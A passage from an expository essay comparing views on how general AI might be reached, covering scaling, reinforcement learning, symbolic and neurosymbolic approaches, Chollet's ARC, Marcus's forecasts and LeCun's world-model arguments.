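The bonus is large when the current screen differs from screens stored from the same episode, and it can be up to five times larger if the screen is also unusual for training as a whole. A high β makes the agent explore, while a β of zero makes it pursue only the game's score. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each combining a value of β with a discount factor, γ, which determines how much delayed rewards count. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for γ¹⁰⁰⁰ of its value, which is about 0.00004 if γ is 0.99 and about 0.9 if γ is 0.9999. The agent needs the higher γ to connect an early mistake in Skiing with the final time.

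Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues then used separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty, because a single network failed when one kind of reward was much larger than the other. In a small test world, the agent scored by walking straight to a coin, which ended the episode, and found novelty by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. A single network struggled to learn both behaviors once the novelty bonus was large, but a pair of networks succeeded. The researchers also added a meta-controller, which picks one of the 32 policies before each episode and favors those that have scored well recently, and doubled the length of the stretches of play from which the network learns.

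In the table, 0 means random play and 100 means the human baseline. In the last column, any score above 100 counts as 100, so that a very high score in one game can't hide a failure in another.

| Agent | Games above the human baseline | Mean score | Mean score, capped at 100 per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662 | 89.9 |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 3,422 | 95.1 |
| R2D2 | 52 | 4,622 | 94.3 |
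| R2D2 variant with a meta-controller | 54 | 5,462 | 96.9 |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766 | 100 |

On ten especially difficult games, each change improved the result, and Agent57 needed all of them to reach 100. This supports the weak hypothesis, at least for the amount of training DeepMind used. But Agent57 also depended on scale. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, while Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

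Better algorithms later reduced the amount of training needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a successor to Agent57, scored about 862,000 points in Asterix after 200 million frames. Agent57 had 2,800 points after 1 billion frames and needed 90 billion to reach 763,000. In some other games, such as Alien, Agent57 still scored higher after its much longer training.

Agent57 was general in a limited sense. The same algorithm, with the same settings, could learn any of the games, but it learned each one from scratch, and a network trained on Skiing could not play Pong.

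### Testing an outsider's description of DeepMind

In 2020 Branwen described DeepMind as replicating a mammalian brain "module by module". In his account, DeepMind expected to invent and tune each piece separately, with few surprises until the final assembly. The reasoning was that rats and people face the same basic problems, so a rat-level AI would then only need to be made larger. He guessed that the work would take another decade or two. He attributed this view mainly to Hassabis and was unsure whether Shane Legg, another founder, shared it. He cited Agent57 as an example of the resulting "contraptions", built by putting in everything to see what worked.

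DeepMind's papers support only part of this. Hassabis and colleagues described the brain as modular and discussed its faculties one at a time. However, they gave no plan for combining them, and they wrote that neuroscience had rarely supplied a finished solution that engineers could copy. More often it had raised useful questions and given researchers a starting point. Branwen's remark about Agent57 is also unfair, because its designers tested whether each new part was necessary. Those parts came mostly from machine learning rather than neuroscience.

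Other work at DeepMind relied on fewer, more general parts. AlphaZero could look ahead in Go only because its programmers had given it the rules. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts how each possible move would change it. It also predicts the reward, the likely outcome and the most promising moves. A search then tries out sequences of moves in this learned model. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real game as long as it leads to good plans. The same method worked for chess, Go, shogi and most Atari games, although it did no better than random play in the Atari game Venture.

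Branwen counts MuZero as evidence for scaling because it learned something that people used to program. A supporter of the weak hypothesis can answer that people still had to think of combining a learned model with search. Both descriptions are accurate, so MuZero does little to settle which view is right. It does show that DeepMind was not committed to building a separate module for every faculty.

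### "Reward is enough"

The clearest disagreement with the modular approach came from DeepMind's own researchers. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that a single objective could give rise to every ability associated with intelligence.

In their framework, an agent receives observations and chooses actions, and at each step its environment returns a number, called the reward. The agent tries to make the total reward as large as possible. A squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. In a rich world, even a trivial reward might be enough to produce a wide range of abilities. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might learn to understand tides,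 persuade people to help, and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero. Go programmers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these together from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But Go is far simpler than a squirrel's environment, and the idea that reward would also be enough there is a conjecture.

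Silver and colleagues also argued that other objectives would not be enough. Prediction helps an agent understand what it observes but not decide what to do. Imitating people may limit a machine to what people already do, and a fixed dataset contains mostly problems that somebody has already solved. A large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would hardly show a machine how to build a nut harvester. Their argument conflicts with both the case for pretraining and the modular approach. Silver and Sutton later extended it in "Era of Experience".

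A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said it rested on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because if any useful ability counts as serving some reward, it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the hypothesis. The stronger conjecture, that learning by trial and error in a rich environment will produce general intelligence, is testable in principle, but Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience it would take. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to reducing all of an agent's goals to one number and favors a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals.

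"Reward is enough" offers an alternative to building a separate module for each faculty, but it is compatible with the weak scaling hypothesis. Silver and colleagues allowed that a good agent might need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They also conceded that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had time to learn that lions are dangerous.

### Copying a brain or evolving one

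Two more direct routes once looked plausible because neither requires anyone to understand intelligence first.

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute laid out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain at a resolution of a few nanometers, software would turn the images into a map of neurons and their connections, and a computer would simulate the mapped network. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation of the firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and one that included electrical behavior within each cell about 10²². The largest supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ in 2022, so the main obstacles to the simpler version are now scanning the brain and interpreting the scans. A map of an adult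 fruit fly's brain published in 2024 covers about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. Even a complete map would not directly show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

The other route is to let intelligence evolve in a simulation. A program would create many agents, keep those that did best, alter them at random, and repeat. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. That is more than 10¹⁷ times the computation used to train GPT-3, and it excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A simulation could need less computation than this, because engineers can select for intelligence directly, or more, because evolution may have needed unusual luck.

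Evolution also adjusts a network slowly. Selection uses little information from each life beyond how many offspring survived, whereas backpropagation calculates a useful change for every parameter after each batch of examples. Silver and colleagues attributed a baby's brain to evolution and much of its development into an adult brain to trial-and-error learning. Engineers with an effective learning method can skip most of the evolutionary process.

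### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever, the best-known recent supporter of the weak hypothesis, was once a leading believer in the strong one. When he was chief scientist of OpenAI, an interview with Patel included a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated". By November 2025 he had founded Safe Superintelligence, and he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

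Sutskever thinks companies liked investing in scaling because adding data and computation to pretraining reliably improved a model, while a research project might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he thinks scaling's success led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He also argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers, since AlexNet ran on two GPUs and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

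Sutskever thinks reliable generalization is missing. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Poor generalization might explain why a model that does brilliantly on difficult tests could fix a bug by introducing another, then fix that one by bringing back the first. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

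Amodei's comparison of pretraining with evolution could explain part of the gap. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. He doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and concludes that people have a better way of learning. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may do mathematics with much older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning.

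He also wants models to learn continually. He thinks the term AGI misleads people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job, which no human can. He would rather build something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Asked how to build one, he said he had ideas but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来* reported that his company, by then valued at $32 billion, had still released no product.

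Hassabis takes a position between Sutskever's and the strong hypothesis. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer would be needed. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses. A model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes on elementary problems. The timeline he gave in October 2026, two to three years, suggests he doesn't expect the remaining breakthroughs to take long.

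### Faculties that nobody built

Supporters of the strong hypothesis reply that researchers have been wrong before about which abilities need new methods. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed learning from a few examples among the main gaps between machines and people, and described several networks that researchers had designed to close it. Three years later GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was 117 times as large, learned from examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* concludes that much research goes into complicated architectures to fix weaknesses that disappear in a larger network.

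Hassabis and colleagues, who included Botvinick, had themselves reported that meta-learning could emerge in a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning.

GPT-3, however, depended on invention as well as scale. It is a transformer, and transformers rely on attention, which lets a network select the relevant parts of its input. Hassabis and colleagues had presented attention, including its early use in machine translation, as an idea that AI took from the study of brains. Attention may have made it unnecessary to borrow other faculties from the brain.

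GPT-3 also lost what it had learned from a prompt once the prompt was gone, because its parameters did not change. This is why Sutskever and Hassabis both still list continual learning among the missing capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on software that kept the model's reasoning between requests, which shows how far a simple substitute for continual learning can go. The model's efficiency on that test weakens Sutskever's claim that models learn much worse than people, at least for short tasks in small artificial worlds. The test did not measure whether a model could keep improving at a job for months.

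Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a missing algorithm. Sutskever expects value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. But he told Patel that anything done with value functions can also be done without them, only more slowly. A laboratory with enough money could therefore do without such an algorithm. He considers models' weak generalization a more fundamental problem.

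## The view that knowledge and reasoning need built-in structure

Sutskever hasn't revealed how he would fix models' weak generalization, but researchers in the logic-inspired tradition have offered an answer for decades. They think adjusting connection strengths teaches a network which things tend to occur together, but that reasoning also needs symbols that keep their meaning wherever they appear, rules that cover every case, and some initial knowledge of objects, causes and other minds. Few of them want to abandon neural networks. In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which is useful but does not replace hammers and wrenches.

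### Reasoning with rules

A symbolic AI program stores facts and rules as sentences in a formal language, and a procedure called an inference engine combines them to reach new conclusions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the person is smiling, the program uses rules like these:

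1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical form, the second rule uses variables: whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y. The engine puts the person in place of x and the daughter in place of y. From this and the first rule, it infers that the person loves the daughter. The third and fourth rules then imply that the person is happy, and the fifth that the person is smiling.

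The variables x and y let one sentence cover every parent, including parents the program has never encountered. The program needs no training examples and can list its steps when asked for a reason. But most everyday rules have exceptions, and the risk of error grows with each step. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, all the steps of a hundred-step argument hold only about 37% of the time.

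### Forty years of Cyc

Somebody also has to write the rules. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that people rarely write down because everybody has it. His staff looked for this knowledge in ordinary sentences, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would then enter the most general rule that usually holds, such as "animals have heads", and add that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life.

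Good generalizations saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. Stating that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would have taken about a hundred million rules. The staff instead gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. Even so, by 2023 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of handwritten statements.

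Speed was another difficulty. Cyc's language can express beliefs about other people's beliefs, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language that rich. The staff therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. For example, one looks up whether one place lies inside another, and a second balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. When it was too slow at a new task, the staff asked experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

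Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds and can trace every step to its source. This account comes from Cyc's founder and an ally, and outsiders have had little chance to test the system because it is proprietary. That may be why Cyc's reception outside the company was lukewarm, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025).

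Cyc is an almost pure example of the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against, and its history mostly supports him. Larger teams generally got less done in total than smaller ones. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus wanted to join Cyc to a language model so that each could check the other's output. They would doubt a claim from the language model if no logical argument supported it, and a conclusion from Cyc if people had never written anything like it.

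The other critics of pure learning want to build in much less than Cyc's staff did, so Cyc's disappointing results don't refute them.

### Combining known parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A tourist who memorizes a phrase book lacks it, because learning one phrase doesn't help with the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that sentences have parts that can trade places without changing meaning. They argued that thoughts must have parts too, since someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

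A neural network can have this property, but nothing guarantees it. Suppose one unit stands for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". The two units have no more in common than any other pair, so the network could learn to use one without the other. If minds worked this way, some animals could learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could not learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected such animals to be uncommon.

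Marcus demonstrated a similar problem in 1997 with a simple task. He taught small networks to copy numbers written in binary, training them only on even numbers. The networks could then copy even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. More units and more layers didn't help.

The network failed because of how it was trained. Training changes a connection in proportion to the number that passes through it, which in the taxi example was the length of the ride. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the connections from that digit carried zeros and never changed. The network instead learned to make the last digit of its answer 0. "Copy the number" and "copy everything but the last digit" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the first because of an inductive bias, an assumption that makes some solutions easier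 to learn than others. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their examples but can't generalize beyond them.

He also cited a 2017 test by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in which recurrent networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in systematic ways. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), the same two researchers reported success with a standard transformer trained on a long series of small invented languages, each with new word meanings. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue circle and "lug fep" three blue circles, then "dax fep" should mean three red circles. People gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and so did the network, which also made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

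The network had no built-in rules for combining symbols, so a network can learn systematicity without them. But Lake and Baroni had chosen training problems that rewarded systematicity, and the network still failed at kinds of combination it had not practiced, such as producing longer sequences. Part of Marcus's objection therefore still holds. Supporters of scaling can answer that a large enough collection of text provides practice in nearly every kind of combination that matters.

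McLaughlin (2009), defending Fodor and Pylyshyn in *Systematicity redux*, describes their challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are not an alternative to one. Many network models had been proposed as answers by 1994, but according to *On being systematically connectionist*, published that year, it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. This question is important to psychologists but matters much less to a company relying on scale, because if training produces something like symbols inside a network, nobody has to build them in.

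### Observing and intervening

Another argument concerns cause and effect. Suppose a room has a dial on the wall, and someone records the dial's position and the temperature for 100 days.

| | Room hot | Room not hot |
|---|---|---|
| Dial high | 40 days | 10 days |
| Dial low | 10 days | 40 days |

The room was hot on 40 of the 50 days when the dial was high, or 80%. This is enough to predict the temperature from the dial, but not to predict what would happen if someone turned the dial to high and left it there. If the dial is a thermostat that controls the heating, the room should be hot on about 80% of days. If it is a thermometer, moving the needle does not heat the room, which will be hot on 50% of days, as before. Either kind of dial could have produced the same table, and another million days of records would not show which kind it is.

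The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won a Turing Award partly for his mathematics of causation, introduced separate notation for observing something and setting it. P(hot | high) is the probability that the room is hot when someone sees that the dial is high, and P(hot | do(high)) is the probability when someone sets it high. In general, calculating the second from observations requires assumptions about what causes what. Marcus raised the same concern about deep learning. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing up causes both.

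One reply is that a language model's training data contain many reports of interventions, not just passive observations. People write down what they did and what happened next in thermostat manuals, repair forums and reports of randomized drug trials. A model that learns to predict these texts learns the results of other people's interventions. A model that works as an agent can also intervene itself, for example by changing a line of code and rerunning the program.

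This reply largely succeeds, because the dial example shows a limit of the data, not of neural networks. A symbolic program with only the table could not identify the dial either. It would need an experiment or outside knowledge, such as what dials on walls usually do, and a network can get both. The objection still applies to systems that learn only from recordings in which nobody acts. The reply also leaves open the harder question of whether language models can work out what causes what in a system that nobody has written about.

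### Learning a letter from one example

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how much practice people and networks need. After training for the equivalent of 924 hours on the Atari game Frostbite, DeepMind's DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions reached up to 96% of the professional's score but also needed very long training. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes. People could also switch to a new goal immediately, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while DQN would have needed retraining.

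Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to "start-up software," their term for concepts present early in childhood. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they understand that other people have goals. A new player therefore sees a character trying to get somewhere, while DQN received only colored pixels and a score. People also learn by building causal models, which let them explain events and plan as well as predict.

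The best evidence that built-in structure helps comes from handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum gave people and programs one drawing of an unfamiliar character, then asked them to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. A random guess would be wrong 95% of the time. Their program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as instructions for drawing it, which list the pen strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and the places where strokes join. Given a new character, BPL searches for instructions that could have produced the drawing. It then checks which of the 20 candidates the same instructions could have produced, allowing for variation in how people draw.

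The programs first studied either 30 or 5 other alphabets. The table shows how often each learner chose the wrong character. It includes results from *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), in which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed later networks. The ranges come from two different sets of five alphabets.

| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
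| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network, trained on many one-example problems | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |
| Siamese network, with added distorted images | 8.0% | Not reported |
| Attentive comparison network, with added rotated and distorted images | 1.5% | Not reported |

People had an error rate of 4.5%. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so BPL's advantage was largest in the conditions closest to human experience. BPL could also draw new examples of a character, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers limited BPL to one stroke per character, so that it could not combine parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

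The comparison was not quite even, because BPL learned from recordings of people's pen strokes as well as from finished images, while the networks had only the images. Its creators had also designed it for drawn characters, so it could not have played Frostbite. With enough extra data, a network can beat both BPL and people, as the last row shows. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* reports that by 2024 deep learning was close to perfect at recognizing a character from one example. It objects that many of these systems had trained on other data first, and that true one-shot learning should start from nothing.

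But people don't start from nothing either. A reviewer of the 2016 paper pointed out that a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience and DQN with none, so the two were not really doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that machines also need rich prior knowledge. They left open how much of a person's start-up software is innate and how much a child learns. Pretraining is one way to supply such knowledge, and GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt shows that it can work. The remaining objection is that pretraining is inefficient, since it uses far more text than a person ever encounters.

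### Skill that data can buy

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is long and technical in full, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* reduces it to a ratio averaged over many tasks:

(skill × generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization here means how far a task departs from what the system and its developers have already seen. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from training. If two systems become equally skilled at the same new task, the one that needed twice the priors and experience is half as intelligent on that task.

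*On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. It describes a program that stores a huge table of game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing useful for another game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were closer to this table than their scores suggested. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 program practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

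Chollet's argument also counts against Cyc. Handwritten knowledge is another way to increase skill, and the ratio penalizes it as much as it penalizes training data. He thinks a machine should start with roughly what a human infant has, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry, and learn the rest efficiently.

The ratio is hard to apply to a language model. Pretraining adds an enormous amount to the denominator, but a person's denominator should include everything evolution built into the brain, and nobody knows how to measure that. Chollet acknowledged the difficulty and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. Under that rule, a comparison between a person and a language model is not strictly valid, whichever it favors. A practical objection to the ratio is that an employer who needs a translator cares whether the translations are good, not how much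 text the translator had to read first. Chollet accepts this for tasks that developers can specify in advance, but he objects to treating such skill as evidence that a system can handle what nobody anticipated.

### Searching for a program

To test for this ability, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. He suggested trying program synthesis, which searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output.

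A tiny puzzle shows how this works. R is a red square, B is a blue one, and a dot is an empty one.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

R R .   . B B    R . .   . . B    R . .   ? ? ?
R . . → . . B    R . . → . . B    . R . → ? ? ?
. . .   . . .    . . .   . . .    R . .   ? ? ?
```

Suppose the solver has four operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it upside down, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, and paint red squares blue. No single operation solves the first example, so the solver tries the 16 programs with two steps. Four of them work, two that combine painting with mirroring and two that combine painting with rotating, in either order. The second example rules out rotating, which would put both blue squares in the top row. The two remaining programs do the same thing, and they turn the test input into blue squares at the top right, center and bottom right.

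The solver found a rule from two examples that will work on a grid of any size. But people had to supply the right operations, and the search grows very quickly as operations are added. Four operations make about a million ten-step programs, while 100 make 10²⁰. A practical solver needs to guess which programs to try first, and a neural network can learn to do this. That is one reason many supporters of program synthesis favor neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with symbolic parts. Also, the shortest program that fits the examples is not always the right one, and Chollet did not expect a preference for simplicity to be enough.

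In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. In an August 2024 talk, summarized in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he said language models' apparent progress in their weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. That December, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original ARC test, he called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

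### What Marcus predicted

Marcus made the most specific forecasts of any critic in this group. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses. He worded most of them as things deep learning could not do "thus far", so later progress would not show that they were wrong in 2018. He forecast that AGI would require other techniques in addition to deep learning. The table lists the claims that are easiest to check.

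| Claim in 2018 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deep learning has no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, such as "a *schmister* is a sister over 10 and under 21" | A network that uses a newly defined word correctly without further training |
| It has little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt | Reliable answers to new questions of this kind |
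| It can't draw open-ended conclusions from a text with anything like human accuracy | Human-level answers that depend on background knowledge the text leaves out |
| It has no general way to handle cases outside its training examples | Reliable success on problems that differ in kind from the training data |
| It has no robust defense against inputs designed to fool it | A network that keeps its accuracy under deliberate attack |

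Marcus supported the last claim with an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test. The average accuracy of 16 networks fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in Nautilus. He opened with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a proponent of deep learning, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do their job better within five years. Marcus argued that scaling laws were only regularities that might not last, and that returns might already be diminishing. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

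That May, in an open letter to Elon Musk, he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

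Marcus offered to concede if AI managed three of the five tasks. These forecasts are much easier to judge than the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, but they test when AI will have certain abilities, not which method will produce them. A hybrid such as AlphaProof, which joins a neural network to a proof checker, could help prove him wrong about the date while supporting his view that networks need symbolic parts.

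## The view that intelligence must be learned from the world and not from text

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton share Marcus's doubts about language models but reject his remedy. Both think a network should learn nearly everything for itself, but they object to today's models learning from text. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it, while Sutton wants them to learn by acting and finding out what happens.

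LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published his plan in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". He wanted machines that learn more like animals and people and that pursue "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards (quoted in Wollowski, 2024). He has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors. The company tells recruits that "real intelligence does not start in language".

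At a conference in Paris in July 2026, Yann LeCun called large language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In November he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The November claim is much narrower because it doesn't cover the leading models, which no longer train on text alone. Each of his two best-known arguments rests on a short calculation.

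### Whether errors compound

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Errors compound as they do in long chains of uncertain rules. With a 1% error rate per token, the chance of producing 100 tokens without an error is 37%, and for 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. Reducing *e* to 0.1% only delays the decline, with the chance reaching 37% at 1,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that the design needed major changes.

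The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and neither assumption fits how models write. Most tokens are easy to get right, so a long answer may contain only a few steps where a serious error is likely. Models can also recover, because although they can't erase a token, they can write that the last line was wrong and start again. Suppose a model that is on course has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and once off course has a 20% chance at each step of fixing the mistake. In the long run it is on course 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.01) = about 95% of the time, whether it takes 100 steps or 10,000.

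Mathematical proofs provide a rough test of LeCun's formula. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, a 2,000-token proof would succeed about once in 500 million attempts. Yet models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either their error rate is far below 1% or they recover from most errors, and probably both are true. The formula still applies when a mistake is permanent, such as when a model working as an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

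### What a child has seen by the age of four

The other calculation compares text with vision. LeCun puts the publicly available text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. At the upper figure, that makes 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve carried about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

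LeCun argues that a small child takes in as much data through one sense as people have put online in text, and that the text leaves out much of what the child learns about objects, space and cause and effect. The two totals are nearly equal, so the calculation doesn't show that language models get less data than a child.

Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. By LeCun's figures, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 20,000 novels. Repetition is useful, as LeCun's supporters could answer, because a network can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. But then the value of the data depends on those relations and not on the number of bytes. Children who are born blind grow up to reason as well as anyone else. They still touch, hear and move about, so this is stronger evidence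 against the importance of vision than against the importance of learning from the world.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun thinks that predicting what comes next, as language models do with text, fails as a way to learn from video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a pencil balanced on its tip could fall either way, a network that must output a single prediction tends to produce a blur of both outcomes. AMI Labs' founding statement, reposted as Conffab's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), likewise calls generative prediction astonishingly successful for language but says it works badly on sensor data, much of which is unpredictable.

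LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract description of the next image and never draws the image. A robot that uses one to plan works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A predictor, another network, takes the embedding and a possible action and predicts the embedding of the image that would follow.
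3. During training, the encoder also processes the image that did follow. The loss is the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.
4. To plan, the encoder processes a picture of the goal. The program runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one that ends nearest the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, for how far a cup is from the left edge of a table and how high it is. The cup is at (2, 0) and the goal is (5, 0). The predictor estimates that pushing right would lead to (4, 0), which is 1 away from the goal, and that lifting would lead to (2, 3), which is 3 + 3 = 6 away, so the robot pushes. Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody chooses what the numbers stand for.

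If the encoder produced the same numbers for every image, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Designers prevent this in different ways. The system in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. Meta's V-JEPA 2 compares its predictions with the output of a second encoder. This second encoder is a slowly changing average of the first, and the training step does not adjust it directly.

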